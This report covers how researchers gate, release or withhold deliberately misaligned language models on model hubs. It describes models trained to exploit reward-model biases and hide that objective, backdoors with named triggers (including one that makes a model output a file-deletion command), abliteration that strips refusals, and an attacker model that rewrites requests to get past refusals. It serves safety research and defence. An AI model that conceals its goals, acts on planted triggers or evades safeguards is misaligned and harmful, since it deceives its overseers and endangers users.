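# Gated access to deliberately misaligned research models on model hubs

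## What is a gated model, and why gate a misaligned one?

A gated model is an AI model that anyone can find on a public website but only approved, logged-in users can download. Some AI safety researchers deliberately train language models to misbehave so they can study how the misbehaviour arises and how to detect it. Some of them publish these models behind a gate.

A user who downloads a model mainly gets its weights, the numbers learned in training. They can then run the model on their own machine, copy it, and change it by further training (fine-tuning) or by editing the weights directly. A model hub is a website that hosts these files. The most important hub for this report is run by the company Hugging Face and hosts over two million models, each in a version-controlled folder called a repository.

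Repositories on Hugging Face are open by default. According to *Gated models*, Hugging Face's documentation page for the feature, an author can turn on access requests. Users must then agree to share their username and email address with the author before they can download anything. The author can have requests approved automatically, which gives everyone who submits the form immediate access, or can accept or reject each one manually. The page lists sharing early research models before a wider release as a common use. A deliberately misaligned model fits that pattern poorly, because the author usually has no safer version on the way and the reasons for gating it still apply more than a year later.

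### Model organisms, backdoors and abliteration

A misaligned model pursues goals, or has habits, that its developers and users do not want. To study misalignment under controlled conditions, researchers deliberately train models to show a misaligned behaviour. They call these models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and laboratory mice.

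Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe a typical one. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model whose weights Meta publishes, and trained it in three stages. First, they trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a chat model's answers during training. Next, they trained it on pairs of answers, favouring the answer that exploited more of the biases. Finally, they used hostile questioning to train it not to admit what it was doing. The resulting model will, for example, put chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, because the documents say that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Before the third stage, automated questioning easily drew out the hidden objective, but afterwards the model almost never admitted it.

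That model shows its behaviour whenever the occasion arises. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, switches on a hidden behaviour. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) trained several open models to ignore any passage between certain markers and handle all other text as usual.

An abliterated model is one whose weights somebody has edited to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) explains the original method, which compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the direction in which the two differ, and removes that direction from the weights. This takes only a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor. Young applied several variants of the technique to ten open models and published most of the edited models, but withheld the five made from Google's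 Gemma-2-27B. The removal can be partial, and some of the edited models still refused a good share of harmful prompts. Abliterated models differ somewhat from the other two kinds because a user may want exactly the behaviour that the edit produces. Many of them are already on Hugging Face.

### Why researchers share such models

Findings about misaligned models depend heavily on the particular model, so outsiders can't check them if researchers publish a paper but keep the model private.

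The chocolate model is a replication of a version of Claude Haiku, whose developer, Anthropic, does not publish its weights. Four teams had tried to work out the original's hidden objective in what researchers call an auditing game. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Two prompting tricks had made the original bring up reward model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but both produced close to nothing on the finished Llama version. Sheshadri and colleagues had changed the base model and simplified part of the training, and either change could explain the difference. Anyone who wants to investigate can now download their version.

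Outside checks have also found defects. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two suites that other groups had released. From one of them, Pando, they took 80 small models, each trained to follow a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models followed their rules, but the training had damaged them in other ways. Their general chat quality averaged 85.7% of the base model's, and a score for how natural their written reasoning looked was 46.7%. Retraining on the same rules with a different method repaired much of this damage. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, also tended to get better at exposing the rule where a model's general abilities recovered most. This correlation is fairly loose, but it suggests that a detection tool can look weak because the test model was badly made.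 Wang and colleagues could only find this out because the Pando weights were public.

Sharing models also lets researchers compare detectors on the same targets. If every group tests its own detector on its own model organism, nobody can tell whether a good result reflects the detector or an easy target. To address this, *AuditBench* provides a suite of models that have different hidden behaviours and differ in how hard they are to question.

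Much of this work requires more than sending prompts and reading answers. In one auditing game, teams with only that kind of access could not pick out models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise made no progress by prompting their finished model. The promising lead was an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. Searching for such features requires the weights, or at least access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary chat access does not provide.

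### What could go wrong

The first harm is that somebody deploys the model by mistake. One of the biases described in the chocolate model's training documents is that reward models mark down health answers that encourage the user to see a doctor. A developer who mistook the model for ordinary Llama could end up with an assistant inclined to leave that advice out. The models that Wang and colleagues trained and released themselves are closer to a real hazard. One leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and another towards a lower dose when the patient is Asian. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that developers who build on open models inherit their flaws. Wang and colleagues argue that a good model organism should stay as close as possible to its base model in everything except the planted behaviour.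 This similarity makes the model more useful for research, but it also makes an accidental deployment harder to notice.

The second harm is deliberate. Someone may use the model for its bad behaviour or pass it off as a normal one. The benefit to a misuser varies widely. An abliterated model will answer requests that the original refuses, whereas a model that adds chocolate to a salad dressing is of little use. The usual test is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. By that test, one more abliterated model on a hub that already has many adds little, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that small increases can add up. Passing off is a particular worry with backdoored models, because a buyer who tests one on ordinary inputs sees ordinary behaviour. Russinovich counts a publisher on a model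 hub among the possible attackers.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Its conference checklist asks authors who release models with a high risk of misuse to add safeguards, such as usage guidelines or access restrictions. The team answered that the question did not apply because they had used their fine-tuned models for evaluation and were not releasing them for deployment.

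The third harm is that the model's files or transcripts end up in the training data of other models. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and text about a misaligned AI, or written by one, might teach a later model to act the same way. The evidence is indirect. The chocolate model was first trained on documents about reward model biases, formatted to imitate ordinary pretraining data, and after that stage alone certain prompts could already draw the objective out of it. So training on documents can instill an objective, but these documents were concentrated and chosen to have an effect, unlike a few stray transcripts in an enormous web crawl. A gate would help only in part, because it keeps crawlers without an account away from the files behind it but does not cover transcripts printed in a paper or a blog post.

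### From withholding to open release

An author who has weighed all this has more choices than "publish" and "don't publish".

| Option | Who gets the weights | What the author can take back later |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights | Nobody outside the team | Nothing has gone out |
| Serve the model through an API | Nobody; users send prompts and receive answers | All access, at any time |
| Share on private request | People to whom the author sends the files | Nothing already sent |
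| Gate with manual approval | Users whose requests the author accepts | Future downloads |
| Gate with automatic approval | Any logged-in user who submits the form | Future downloads |
| Publish openly | Anyone | The author's own copy on the hub |

An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software send requests to a model running on servers the author controls. This option best combines outside use with control, and some APIs allow fine-tuning as well as prompting. But the author has to pay for the servers for as long as anyone wants to use the model, and most APIs don't show users the model's internal activity. Granting access by private request is the informal version of a gate. In February 2023, Meta granted researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*).

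Policy researchers have drawn up several scales of model openness, and they disagree about where gating belongs. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, has six levels from fully closed to fully open, and treats gating as a separate choice that a model's author can add to a hosted or downloadable model. Brammer has seven levels and puts gated download one step below ungated download. The table of release options in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate row for gated download and counts any model with downloadable weights as open-weight. Brammer's scale shows who can get access, but the report's table more accurately reflects what happens after the download.

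The most important distinction in the table is between the API and everything below it. When the author hosts the model, every answer passes through the author's servers, so the author can see who is using the model and for what, repair a fault for all users at once, or switch the model off. The author can do none of this with a downloaded copy. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) describe models that run on a user's own hardware as hard or impossible to monitor. They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, so cost offers some protection for very large models. It offers hardly any for model organisms like the Pando ones, which build on a model about two hundred times smaller.

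Nobody can recall the weights once they have been downloaded. A hub can delete a repository, which makes the model harder for casual users to get, but people who already have copies can keep them or upload them elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks of released weights as spreading irreversibly across borders. Gating does not change this. Hugging Face lets authors block a user at any time and without notice, even after approval, but the block only stops further downloads, and the user's existing copy still works. The author's only real chance to keep the weights from someone is therefore before that person's first download, by withholding approval if it is manual or by blocking the person in advance if it is automatic.

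## How does an access gate on Hugging Face work?

An author turns on access requests on the model's settings page. Approval is automatic by default, so an author who wants to be able to refuse someone before the first download usually has to switch to manual approval. Under either setting, Hugging Face gives access to individual accounts and never to a whole organisation, so ten people in one laboratory have to make ten requests.

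*Organizations*, a Hugging Face overview page, suggests access requests for organisations that need to track who has access to a model or dataset for licensing or privacy reasons. Automatic approval, the default, is enough for this because it gives the author a list of users. An author who wants to keep strangers away from the weights needs manual approval and time to read the requests.

### Setting up the gate

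With manual approval, the author can also add users who never made a request, such as known collaborators, and choose to be emailed about new requests immediately or once a day. The emails go to the author's main address or, if an organisation owns the model, to its first five administrators, unless someone enters a different address. If those administrators have left a research group, the group may not notice new requests.

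The model's author writes the form in a block of settings at the top of the model card, the README file that describes the model. Besides the username and email address, the form can include text fields, checkboxes, dates, a list of countries and menus with fixed options. The author has to judge whether the answers are true. The author can also put a message above the form and reword its heading, description and button. If the message sets out terms, the form becomes a click-through agreement, which a user accepts by ticking a box or pressing a button before downloading.

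Another line in the same block blocks users in the European Union. Hugging Face offers this setting for models whose licence forbids distribution there, and it works only on gated models. The hub locates users by IP address, so someone in Paris who connects through a server in Zurich would probably get past it. Hugging Face documents no equivalent for other regions. To keep a model out of another country, an author can ask for the user's country on the form and reject requests by hand.

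Many research groups publish through an organisation account with several members. Hugging Face's *Document org-member gating option for gated repos*, a 2026 change to the company's documentation, describes a new option that requires these members to request access like anybody else, even if they can write to the organisation's repositories. The organisation's administrators, the person who created the repository, and administrators of any resource group it belongs to still get in directly. The option matters for a group that gives accounts to students or short-term visitors, who could otherwise skip the form.

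An organisation on a paid plan can also group several models in a collection that needs only one access request, as Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains. Approval for one model gives access to all of them, including any the organisation adds later. That would suit a family of related model organisms, since a researcher who wants to compare twelve models would apply only once. But someone approved for a harmless model would also automatically get access to a more dangerous one if the organisation later added it to the collection.

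### Reviewing requests and taking access back

The author sees pending, accepted and rejected users in three lists and can move people between them. Hugging Face has since added a fourth status, reset, which the author can set through the API.

| Status | Can the user download? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | No | The author accepts or rejects the request |
| Accepted | Yes | The author can reject the user or cancel the approval at any time |
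| Rejected | No | The user cannot apply again |
| Reset | No | The user gets an email and can agree to the terms and apply again |

Cancelling an approval puts the user's request back in the queue, while a reset makes the user submit a new one. An author who has tightened the terms could therefore reset everyone, so that users must agree to the new version before downloading anything more.

Users whose requests are rejected may not learn why, and may have to ask the author to reconsider. On the public discussion page of SAM 3.1, a Meta model that marks out objects in images and video, bugs-creator asked Meta to reopen a rejected request and promised not to redistribute the weights (*Request to reset and reconsider rejected SAM 3.1 access*). liangzi001 made a similar request and complained of getting no reason (*Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*). Authors who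 reject a request through the API can attach a reason of up to 200 characters. However, a team that hosts gated medical models reported on Hugging Face's forum that the website had no field for a reason, and that a reason sent through the API did not reach the user. Hugging Face may have fixed this since. An author who receives a promising but badly completed form would still do better to leave it pending or reset it than to reject it.

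The API also covers the rest of the review process. A program with a token that can write to the repository can list requests, accept or reject them, and grant access to users who never asked. This lets authors screen applicants elsewhere, as Meta did for the first release of Llama 2 by having people apply on its own website. An author can ask for applicants' Hugging Face usernames on an external site and have a script approve those who meet the conditions. Some authors use the same method to grant access after a payment. The gate must be set to manual approval, because otherwise users get access before the script has run.

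The "manual" setting does not necessarily mean that a person reviews each request. An author could write a script that accepts every request within seconds, which would differ very little from automatic approval. When two sites screen requests for the same model separately, the results can contradict each other. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had obtained the model from Meta's website but could not get it on Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta made the decision and that Hugging Face does not, in principle, intervene.

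The author can download a report of all requests as a structured text file. Each entry gives:

- the user's ID, email address and full name as shown on the hub
- the status of the request
- the time of the request and, in the current version, the time of the decision.

The settings page holds users' answers to any extra questions. The fields that Hugging Face lists for the report don't include whether a user downloaded the model, which files they took or how often. If a copy turns up on another site, the author can use the report to see who had permission to download the model, but not who passed it on. The list of possible sources could be very long for a popular model with automatic approval, but quite short for a model organism with twenty approved users.

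### What the user sees

The model card and discussion page of a gated model stay open to everyone. Hugging Face tells visitors without access that they "can list files but not access them". The file names may show, for example, that the repository contains only a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that alters a base model's behaviour when loaded with it. The gate also covers files other than the weights. In *Access issues for gated repos*, a user's script failed on a small configuration file.

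To request access, the user has to log in and fill out the form in a browser. Hugging Face stores the user's contact details in a database, according to its *Gated datasets*, an older page on the same feature for datasets. Once the user has access, they only need to be logged in to download files in the browser. A script needs an access token, a secret string that lets it download files with the rights of the user's account. The user can enter the token once on their machine with `hf auth login` or pass it to the script directly.

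The hub returns error 401, with the message "You must be authenticated to access it", when a script does not identify its user. It returns error 403 when the script sends a valid token but the token's account does not have permission. The user in *Cannot access gated repo for pyannote/speaker-diarization-3.1* got error 403 after passing the token explicitly to make sure the script was sending it.

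Access belongs to an account, so software acting for that account has it too. In June 2026 Hugging Face extended this to automated build jobs, which run on services such as GitHub whenever a developer changes code. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), these jobs can now read any gated repository the user has access to, without a stored token. This removes a secret that somebody could steal. But the machine that downloads the model may be far from the person who filled out the form.

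### An example

Suppose that a small research group has trained a chat model with eight billion parameters to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. On all other requests it writes normal code. The group wants other researchers to test their backdoor detectors on it, and puts this at the top of the model card:

```yaml
---
extra_gated_heading: "Request access to a backdoored model"
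extra_gated_description: "We read new requests every Monday."
extra_gated_prompt: "We trained this model to write insecure code when it sees a trigger phrase. By requesting access, you agree not to deploy it and not to share the weights."
extra_gated_fields:
  Affiliation: text
  Country: country
  Link to your research: text
  Planned use:
    type: select
    options:
      - Testing a backdoor detector
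      - Interpretability research
      - Teaching
      - Something else
  I will keep this model away from real users: checkbox
extra_gated_button_content: "Agree and send request"
---
```

The group then turns on access requests on the settings page. Everyone can see the model card and the file names, so the group leaves the trigger phrase out of them and puts it in a text file inside the repository, where only approved users can read it.

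An anonymous script that tries to download the repository gets error 401 on the first gated file. The script may be a web crawler collecting training data, or the program of a developer who found the name in a list of coding models. To continue, the developer has to open the page in a browser, where the heading describes the model as backdoored. That warning may help a developer who would have used the model by mistake as much as the gate does.

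Next, a logged-in user fills out the form. Under automatic approval, the user gets access to the files as soon as they submit it, whatever they wrote, even if their stated purpose is "Something else". Nobody has to follow the research link first. The group can later review the list of accepted users and reject anyone who seems suspicious, but by then the user may already have downloaded the model.

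Under manual approval, the same user joins the pending list, and a script using their token gets a 403 error. On Monday the group follows the link, finds a paper on backdoor detection and accepts the request. The user then reruns the unchanged script, which downloads about 16 gigabytes of weights.

Three weeks later the group learns that the user invented the affiliation and copied the research link from someone else, so it moves the user to the rejected list. That account can no longer download the files or apply again. The user's existing copy still works, and so does the trigger, because the user has the text file too. The report shows a rejected user and two dates, so the group can't tell from it whether the user has a copy. A small drawback of the block is that if the group later uploads a corrected version or adds a warning to the locked files, the person it has most reason to worry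 about will keep using the old version.

### How common are gates?

The best available estimate, from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), is that gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team had access to its internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day so that programs that repeatedly fetch the same model would not dominate the data. They then took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for just under half of all downloads. Trained annotators recorded whether each model's page had a gate and what the gate required.

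The 3.6% consists of 2.4% for models whose users only had to accept conditions and 1.2% for models whose users were also asked for information. Longpre and colleagues describe gating as on the rise, and both shares are higher than they were over the whole period before 2025. But the larger share was down from 3.3% in 2024. The main example they give is Meta's Llama models, and a few releases of that size could change the total considerably in either direction.

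This figure covers only the 2,875 most popular model repositories, so it doesn't show how many repositories on the hub have a gate. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, and the sample is about a tenth of one per cent of those. A model organism with fifty downloads would not have been included. A gate probably also lowers a model's download count, because scripts without a token can't download the model. The annotators did not separate automatic from manual approval, and that difference matters more to someone releasing a misaligned model than the total number of gated repositories.

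*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), which looked at how developers moved to a safer file format for weights, provides a count of gated repositories for one unusual group. It selected 1,034 repositories that were at least two years old and still in use, and had to drop two (about 0.2%) because of gates. All 1,034 date from before September 2022, so the figure is a poor guide to newer models.

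### Gates on other platforms

Amazon's SageMaker JumpStart, a catalogue of models in its cloud service, has gated models that work much like Hugging Face's automatic approval. According to AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models*, a user who accepts the licence can use the model and fine-tune it. Only the customer's account administrator can add restrictions, by forbidding fine-tuning of gated models or limiting staff to selected models. These controls protect a company from its employees' choices but give the model's author no say over individual users.

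Docker Hub, which hosts packaged software, lets publishers choose their users. In its "gated distribution", as Docker's *Access management* describes it, a publisher invites outsiders by email, and they can download the packages but not change them. There is no public request form, so the publisher doesn't have to assess requests from strangers. This would be safer for a model organism than an open form, but researchers the publisher doesn't know would have to find another way to ask for access.

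## Which misaligned research models are gated, open or withheld?

Researchers have no common rule for releasing misaligned models. Of the teams in the table below, only Russinovich and Young gated any weights, and only Russinovich approves requests one by one. The other teams either published their models openly or withheld them.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests until a defender model answered them, while also training the defender to resist. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built backdoored models to test a method for removing backdoors.

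| Models | Behaviour | Release choice | Stated reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich's backdoored models | Ignore any text between certain markers | Gated, manual approval, research only | Anyone could use the files directly |
| Young's five OLMo-2-32B models | Refuse fewer harmful requests | Gated, automatic approval | He found no public equivalent |
| Young's five Gemma-2-27B models | Refuse fewer harmful requests | Withheld | The licence may forbid sharing them |
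| Young's other 36 models | Most refuse fewer harmful requests | Open | Equivalents are already public, and others can check the results |
| The attacker of Yu and colleagues | Rewrites harmful requests to get past refusals | Withheld | Misuse |
| The backdoored models of Chen and colleagues | Give wrong or harmful answers after a trigger | Withheld | Helping attackers, and third-party licences |
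| The chocolate model of Sheshadri and colleagues | Exploits reward model biases and hides it | Open | Outsiders can study a copy of a private model |
| AuditBench's 56 models | Various hidden behaviours | Open | A shared test for auditing methods |

Researchers who study emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned, have also published models openly. The table is too small to show how often researchers use gates, but it shows that teams with similar concerns have made very different choices.

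### Could someone use the file as it is?

Russinovich gates his backdoored models because they are "directly usable artifacts". An attacker with one could upload it to a hub under an ordinary name and wait for a company to use it to review code or sort security alerts. The attacker would then have to get marked text into the model's input, for example by adding it to a shared code repository. The model would skip the marked part and report that it had found nothing. An uncompromised model would also find nothing most of the time, so people would have little reason to check the report.

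Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the backdoor. A crude early version lowered its model's score on a test of school mathematics by 21.7 points, but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, scored one or two points higher with the final version than without it. Users are also unlikely to trigger the backdoor by accident. The trigger combines angle quotation marks with the letter x, and Russinovich found no complete trigger in 200,000 French and Russian Wikipedia pages, although more than half of them use those quotation marks.

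The backdoor works only on the kinds of text that the training covered, and Russinovich had to add 8,000 code documents to make a model overlook planted security flaws in code. A company that deployed one of the models by mistake would probably not be harmed until somebody exploited the trigger, but any reader could try because the trigger is printed in the paper.

The attacker model in *DACE* is at least as easy to use, because it doesn't require a victim to install anything. Yu and colleagues tested it with 600 harmful requests on four models that were not used in its training. Requests rewritten by an untrained model succeeded 33% of the time on average, compared with 68% for those rewritten by the trained attacker. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 25% to 65%. Someone with the weights could start sending the attacker's output to a commercial chatbot the same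 day. Yu and colleagues withheld the attacker but released the defender.

Usability explains these two decisions fairly well, but not Young's. The user of an abliterated model can just ask for what they want, without a trigger or a second model. If usability determined access, Young's models would be among the most restricted in the table, but he published 36 of the 46 openly.

### Does an equivalent already exist?

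Young argues that open release is justified because comparable models are already available. For nine of his ten base models, he found abliterated or otherwise uncensored versions that other people had put online. He found none for OLMo-2-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, so he gated his five versions of that model.

Applying the marginal risk test to each base model separately identifies the five models that add most to what was already available. However, as Young himself writes, their automatic gate "does not limit who can obtain the weights".

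Another weakness of the argument is that Young claims comparable models exist but explicitly does not claim that they work equally well. He measured public versions of five of the nine base models and only confirmed that versions of the other four existed. The results of edits can vary widely, and a model that still refuses most harmful requests is a poor substitute for one that answers them. One of his own edits made Gemma-4-31B refuse more harmful prompts than it had before.

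The argument also gets easier to make with every release. Young found no public abliterated version of OLMo-2-32B, and now there are five. The next author who edits that model can point to Young's version and publish without a gate. If everyone reasons this way, only the first release for each base model needs a justification, and its author may not have considered whether to gate it.

However, the absence of a public abliterated OLMo-2-32B may mean very little. Automated abliteration tools are free, so someone who wanted one could have made it, and perhaps nobody had bothered. Estimating how much effort the release saves a misuser would be more informative, but it is harder than searching Hugging Face for an existing version.

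Anyone can download Young's abliterated versions of the newer Olmo-3.1-32B without passing a gate, but these models are less compliant than the gated OLMo-2 versions. After the original abliteration method and its close variants, the newer model's refusal rate on the test prompts was still about 37 percentage points higher than the older one's. The ungated models are therefore not equivalent to the gated ones, and their availability does not make the gate on OLMo-2 pointless.

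Yu and colleagues could not easily have used the argument because, by their own measurements, publishing their attacker would have made a better tool available. It reached 68% on a test where the strongest version of the earlier attacker they compared it with, from a project called MAGIC, averaged 47%.

The argument hardly matters for model organisms such as the chocolate model, which was released because outsiders had no equivalent. The lack of an equivalent is a reason for caution only if a misuser would want the behaviour.

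### Licences

Young withheld his five versions of Gemma-2-27B because he was not confident that Google's Prohibited Use Policy for the model allowed him to share them. The policy forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". Another user had already posted an abliterated version of the same model on Hugging Face.

Google released the newer Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence without this ban, and Young published his edits of Gemma-4-31B openly. The edited versions of older Gemma models are private. The equivalents argument alone doesn't explain this difference, since it would have led to both being open.

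Chen and colleagues also cite third-party licences, alongside the danger of helping attackers, but don't say which reason applies to which of their backdoored models. Authors sometimes withhold a model because of a licence, so withholding doesn't always mean that they consider it dangerous. Nor does open release show that a model has passed a safety assessment.

### How harmful is the behaviour?

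Teams' choices to gate, release or withhold models do not match the harm those models could do. Chen and colleagues withheld all the backdoored models in *Lethe*, though some of the backdoors are very mild. In one, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative answers "positive" whenever the words "instantly" and "frankly" both appear. Others make a chat model produce harmful answers.

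The biased medical models that Wang and colleagues released could hurt people if a clinic deployed them, even without an attacker. A mislabelled film review could do much less damage, so a rule based on harm would have restricted the medical models first.

Professional habit may explain part of the difference. Russinovich and Chen and colleagues treat backdoors as a security problem, and security researchers tend to think of a backdoored model as an attack tool. People who study auditing think of their models as specimens that others need to examine. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and it doesn't fit Young, who treats abliteration as a security problem but still publishes most of his models.

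Within a single release, harm can matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues divided theirs into several parts:

- the defender, the training code and the evaluation tools are public
- the attacker's weights are withheld
- an edited collection of successful attacks is public, with the operational details removed
- the full collection is available to people who agree not to misuse it.

The final collection covers all 120 combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, so it would give someone who wanted to misuse it a broad set of working examples. The agreement applies to this text, and no model weights in *DACE* are gated.

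The team could split the release this way because they could edit individual prompts, removing a dangerous detail while leaving the prompt's structure intact. Nobody can currently edit a model this way reliably, so its author has to decide whether to release, gate or withhold the whole file.

Young also kept the answers to harmful prompts private, though he published labels showing whether each answer was a refusal. Withholding the answers gives limited protection, because most of the prompts come from public test sets and he generated each answer with a setting that always picks the most likely next word. Anyone who runs one of the 36 open models on those prompts should get nearly the same text. Keeping the answers offline does keep them out of web crawls.

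### Would a gate spoil a shared test?

A model organism used as a common test is more useful when many people can access it. A manual gate would make AuditBench somewhat less useful, since its developers would then decide whose auditing method gets tested.

Publishing only a model's recipe may not be enough, because two laboratories that follow it could easily end up testing their detectors on noticeably different models. When Young used one of his editing methods to rebuild a model on a different graphics card, the number of refusals changed by between five and nine out of 100, compared with at most two on the original machine. Repeating the whole search with a different random seed made a bigger difference, changing the refusal rate of all ten smaller models he tried, typically by about nine percentage points and in one case by 25.

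He gives this as a reason for publishing the weights, and it is a good one. It also applies to studies whose models stay private. In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues report that their method reduces the success rate of advanced attacks by up to 98%, based on eight kinds of attack and five language models. They say they provide everything needed to replicate the results except the backdoored models. A sceptic would have to rebuild those models, and if the method then performed worse, neither side could tell whether the method or the rebuilt models were the cause. Outsiders also cannot check the original models for unintended damage, the way Wang and colleagues checked the Pando models.

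Russinovich publishes his detectors and the programs that generate his training data, but shares the backdoored models only with people he approves. A researcher who wants to try a rival detector on the original models can ask him for them. This preserves most of the scientific value if he answers requests promptly and doesn't turn away critics. With an automatic gate, access would no longer depend on one person, but nobody would review requests for files that he considers ready to use.

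### Publishing the recipe and keeping the weights

Teams that restrict their weights usually publish much of what someone would need to make new ones. Young released the settings for every run, including those that produced the withheld Gemma models. Yu and colleagues describe the attacker's training in pseudocode and give the settings and prompts. Chen and colleagues list the training settings for several of their backdoors and the model layers they edited.

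Russinovich defends this practice by arguing that his attack takes only "a fine-tuning API and one idea", so secrecy would barely slow an attacker down. He argues that publication helps defenders more, because detecting the attack is harder than carrying it out and an auditor can easily get the details of calibration wrong. Gating the weights is still consistent with this argument, because someone with only the recipe has to gather data and train a model, work that the finished weights would spare them, even if the smallest model needed only a single graphics processor.

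The argument is weaker for an attack that is difficult to invent. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A masked diffusion model writes by filling in a row of blanks over many steps. Most chat models write one word after another, and the standard ways of planting a backdoor in those do not carry over well. When the team only added training examples that paired a trigger with the desired output, the backdoor was unreliable.

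Cao and colleagues then changed the training process. Normally, the model learns to fill in blanks that replace some of the words in a text. On the poisoned examples, they replaced some of the blanks with the trigger, so that the model learned to turn the trigger into the attacker's text. Poisoning 0.1% of the examples this way gave a success rate of nearly 100% in a small model. In a version of LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, the backdoor worked every time, while the share of ordinary questions answered well fell only from 85.3% to 82.0%.

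The paper contains the derivation, the training procedure and the trigger words, so a competent reader could build a similar model with their own trigger even if nobody hosted the weights. One of the paper's triggers, the word "smirked", makes the model output a command that deletes the user's files. Cao and colleagues say that theirs is the first systematic study of such backdoors, so the argument that equivalents already exist would not support publishing the method either. Gating the weights does not restrict access to the method, which was not available before.

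Publishing may still have been right. Developers can't defend against an attack they have never heard of, and the simple defences the team tried worked poorly. Rewording the user's question before it reached the model left the attack working 95% of the time and made ordinary answers considerably worse. But for now the paper gives attackers a working method and defenders mostly a warning. In Russinovich's case, defenders also get a set of detectors.

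### Should the trigger stay secret?

Chen and colleagues say they withhold both the weights and the concrete triggers to avoid helping attackers. But an appendix to their paper gives several triggers, including the two words in the film review example and the letters "tq" for two other attacks. This slip probably does no harm, because a trigger is useful only to someone with access to a model that responds to it, and the team has not released those models.

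Keeping the trigger secret matters more once copies of a backdoored model are in circulation, because someone who knows the trigger can exploit the model but can also recognise it. Russinovich describes a simple test in which the tester places an invented fact between the markers and asks the model about it. The unmodified models answered all eight such questions correctly, and the backdoored ones answered none correctly.

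Finding the backdoor is much harder without the trigger. Russinovich's program searched for the trigger by repeatedly adjusting a guess and tracking how the model's attention shifted, but never found it. When he gave the program a list of 192 candidates that included the true trigger, it ranked the true one first for every backdoored model he tried. An auditor can therefore find the backdoor from the weights with a good list of candidates, but probably not without any idea where to start.

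Gating the trigger along with the weights, as in the earlier example of the insecure code model, makes a leaked copy harder for an outsider to exploit. But it also means that a company that has unknowingly downloaded a leaked copy lacks the easiest way to detect it, which is an argument for publishing the trigger even when the weights are gated.

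## How well can an author check who is asking?

An author can usually verify a requester's identity with some effort, but it is much harder to find out what that person will do with the model. Authors care mostly about how the model will be used, so they use identity and affiliation as rough evidence of good intentions.

### What a request shows

A standard request on Hugging Face gives the author very little evidence.

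| What the author sees | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Username | Someone has a Hugging Face account |
| Full name | Which name the user has put on their profile |
| Email address | Not much until the author writes to it; a reply shows that the requester can read mail there |
| Answers to extra questions | What the requester is willing to claim |

Some authors ask for much more. The form in Meta's *SAM 3.1* model card has fields for first and last name, date of birth, country, affiliation, job title and the location of the user's IP address. The user types in all of these except the last, so Meta can compare the IP location with the stated country. A mismatch may only mean that the user is travelling or connecting through a server abroad.

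A longer form gives the author more details to check against each other, but each answer is still only the requester's claim. The form also collects personal data that the author has to protect. A small research group that asks for dates of birth must keep them safe, even though they don't help it decide who should have a backdoored model.

Links are more useful, provided the author checks who controls the linked page. In the earlier insecure code model example, the requester copied someone else's research link. The group could have prevented this by asking the requester to add their Hugging Face username to the linked page. After Meta rejected his request for SAM 3.1, liangzi001 added a public project page and updated his Hugging Face profile so that Meta could verify his identity. If two pages link to each other, the same person probably controls both. The author then knows that the requester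 has done some relevant work, but not what they plan to do next.

### Stronger checks

An institutional email address shows that a university or company gave the person an account. Universities give accounts to undergraduates, administrators and visitors, so the address doesn't show that its owner does research. It also doesn't show that anyone else there knows about the request. If the requester's Hugging Face account uses a personal address, the author can ask them to write from their institutional one.

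A publication record shows that a researcher exists, but an impostor can give that researcher's name. ORCID, a service that gives researchers a permanent identification number, can partly solve this problem because applicants have to log in to link their record to another site. Each record also shows where its entries came from (ORCID, 2022). Entries confirmed by others, such as a job confirmed by a university or a paper confirmed by a publisher, are harder to fake than those researchers add themselves. On Hugging Face, an author could only ask for the number in a text field, and would need another way to confirm that it belongs to the applicant.

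The author can ask a referee about the applicant. A student's supervisor can confirm that the student belongs to the group and that the project exists, and has some reputation to lose if the student misuses the model. But an applicant who invents a referee can also invent the referee's email address, so the author should look up the address independently, for example on the university's website.

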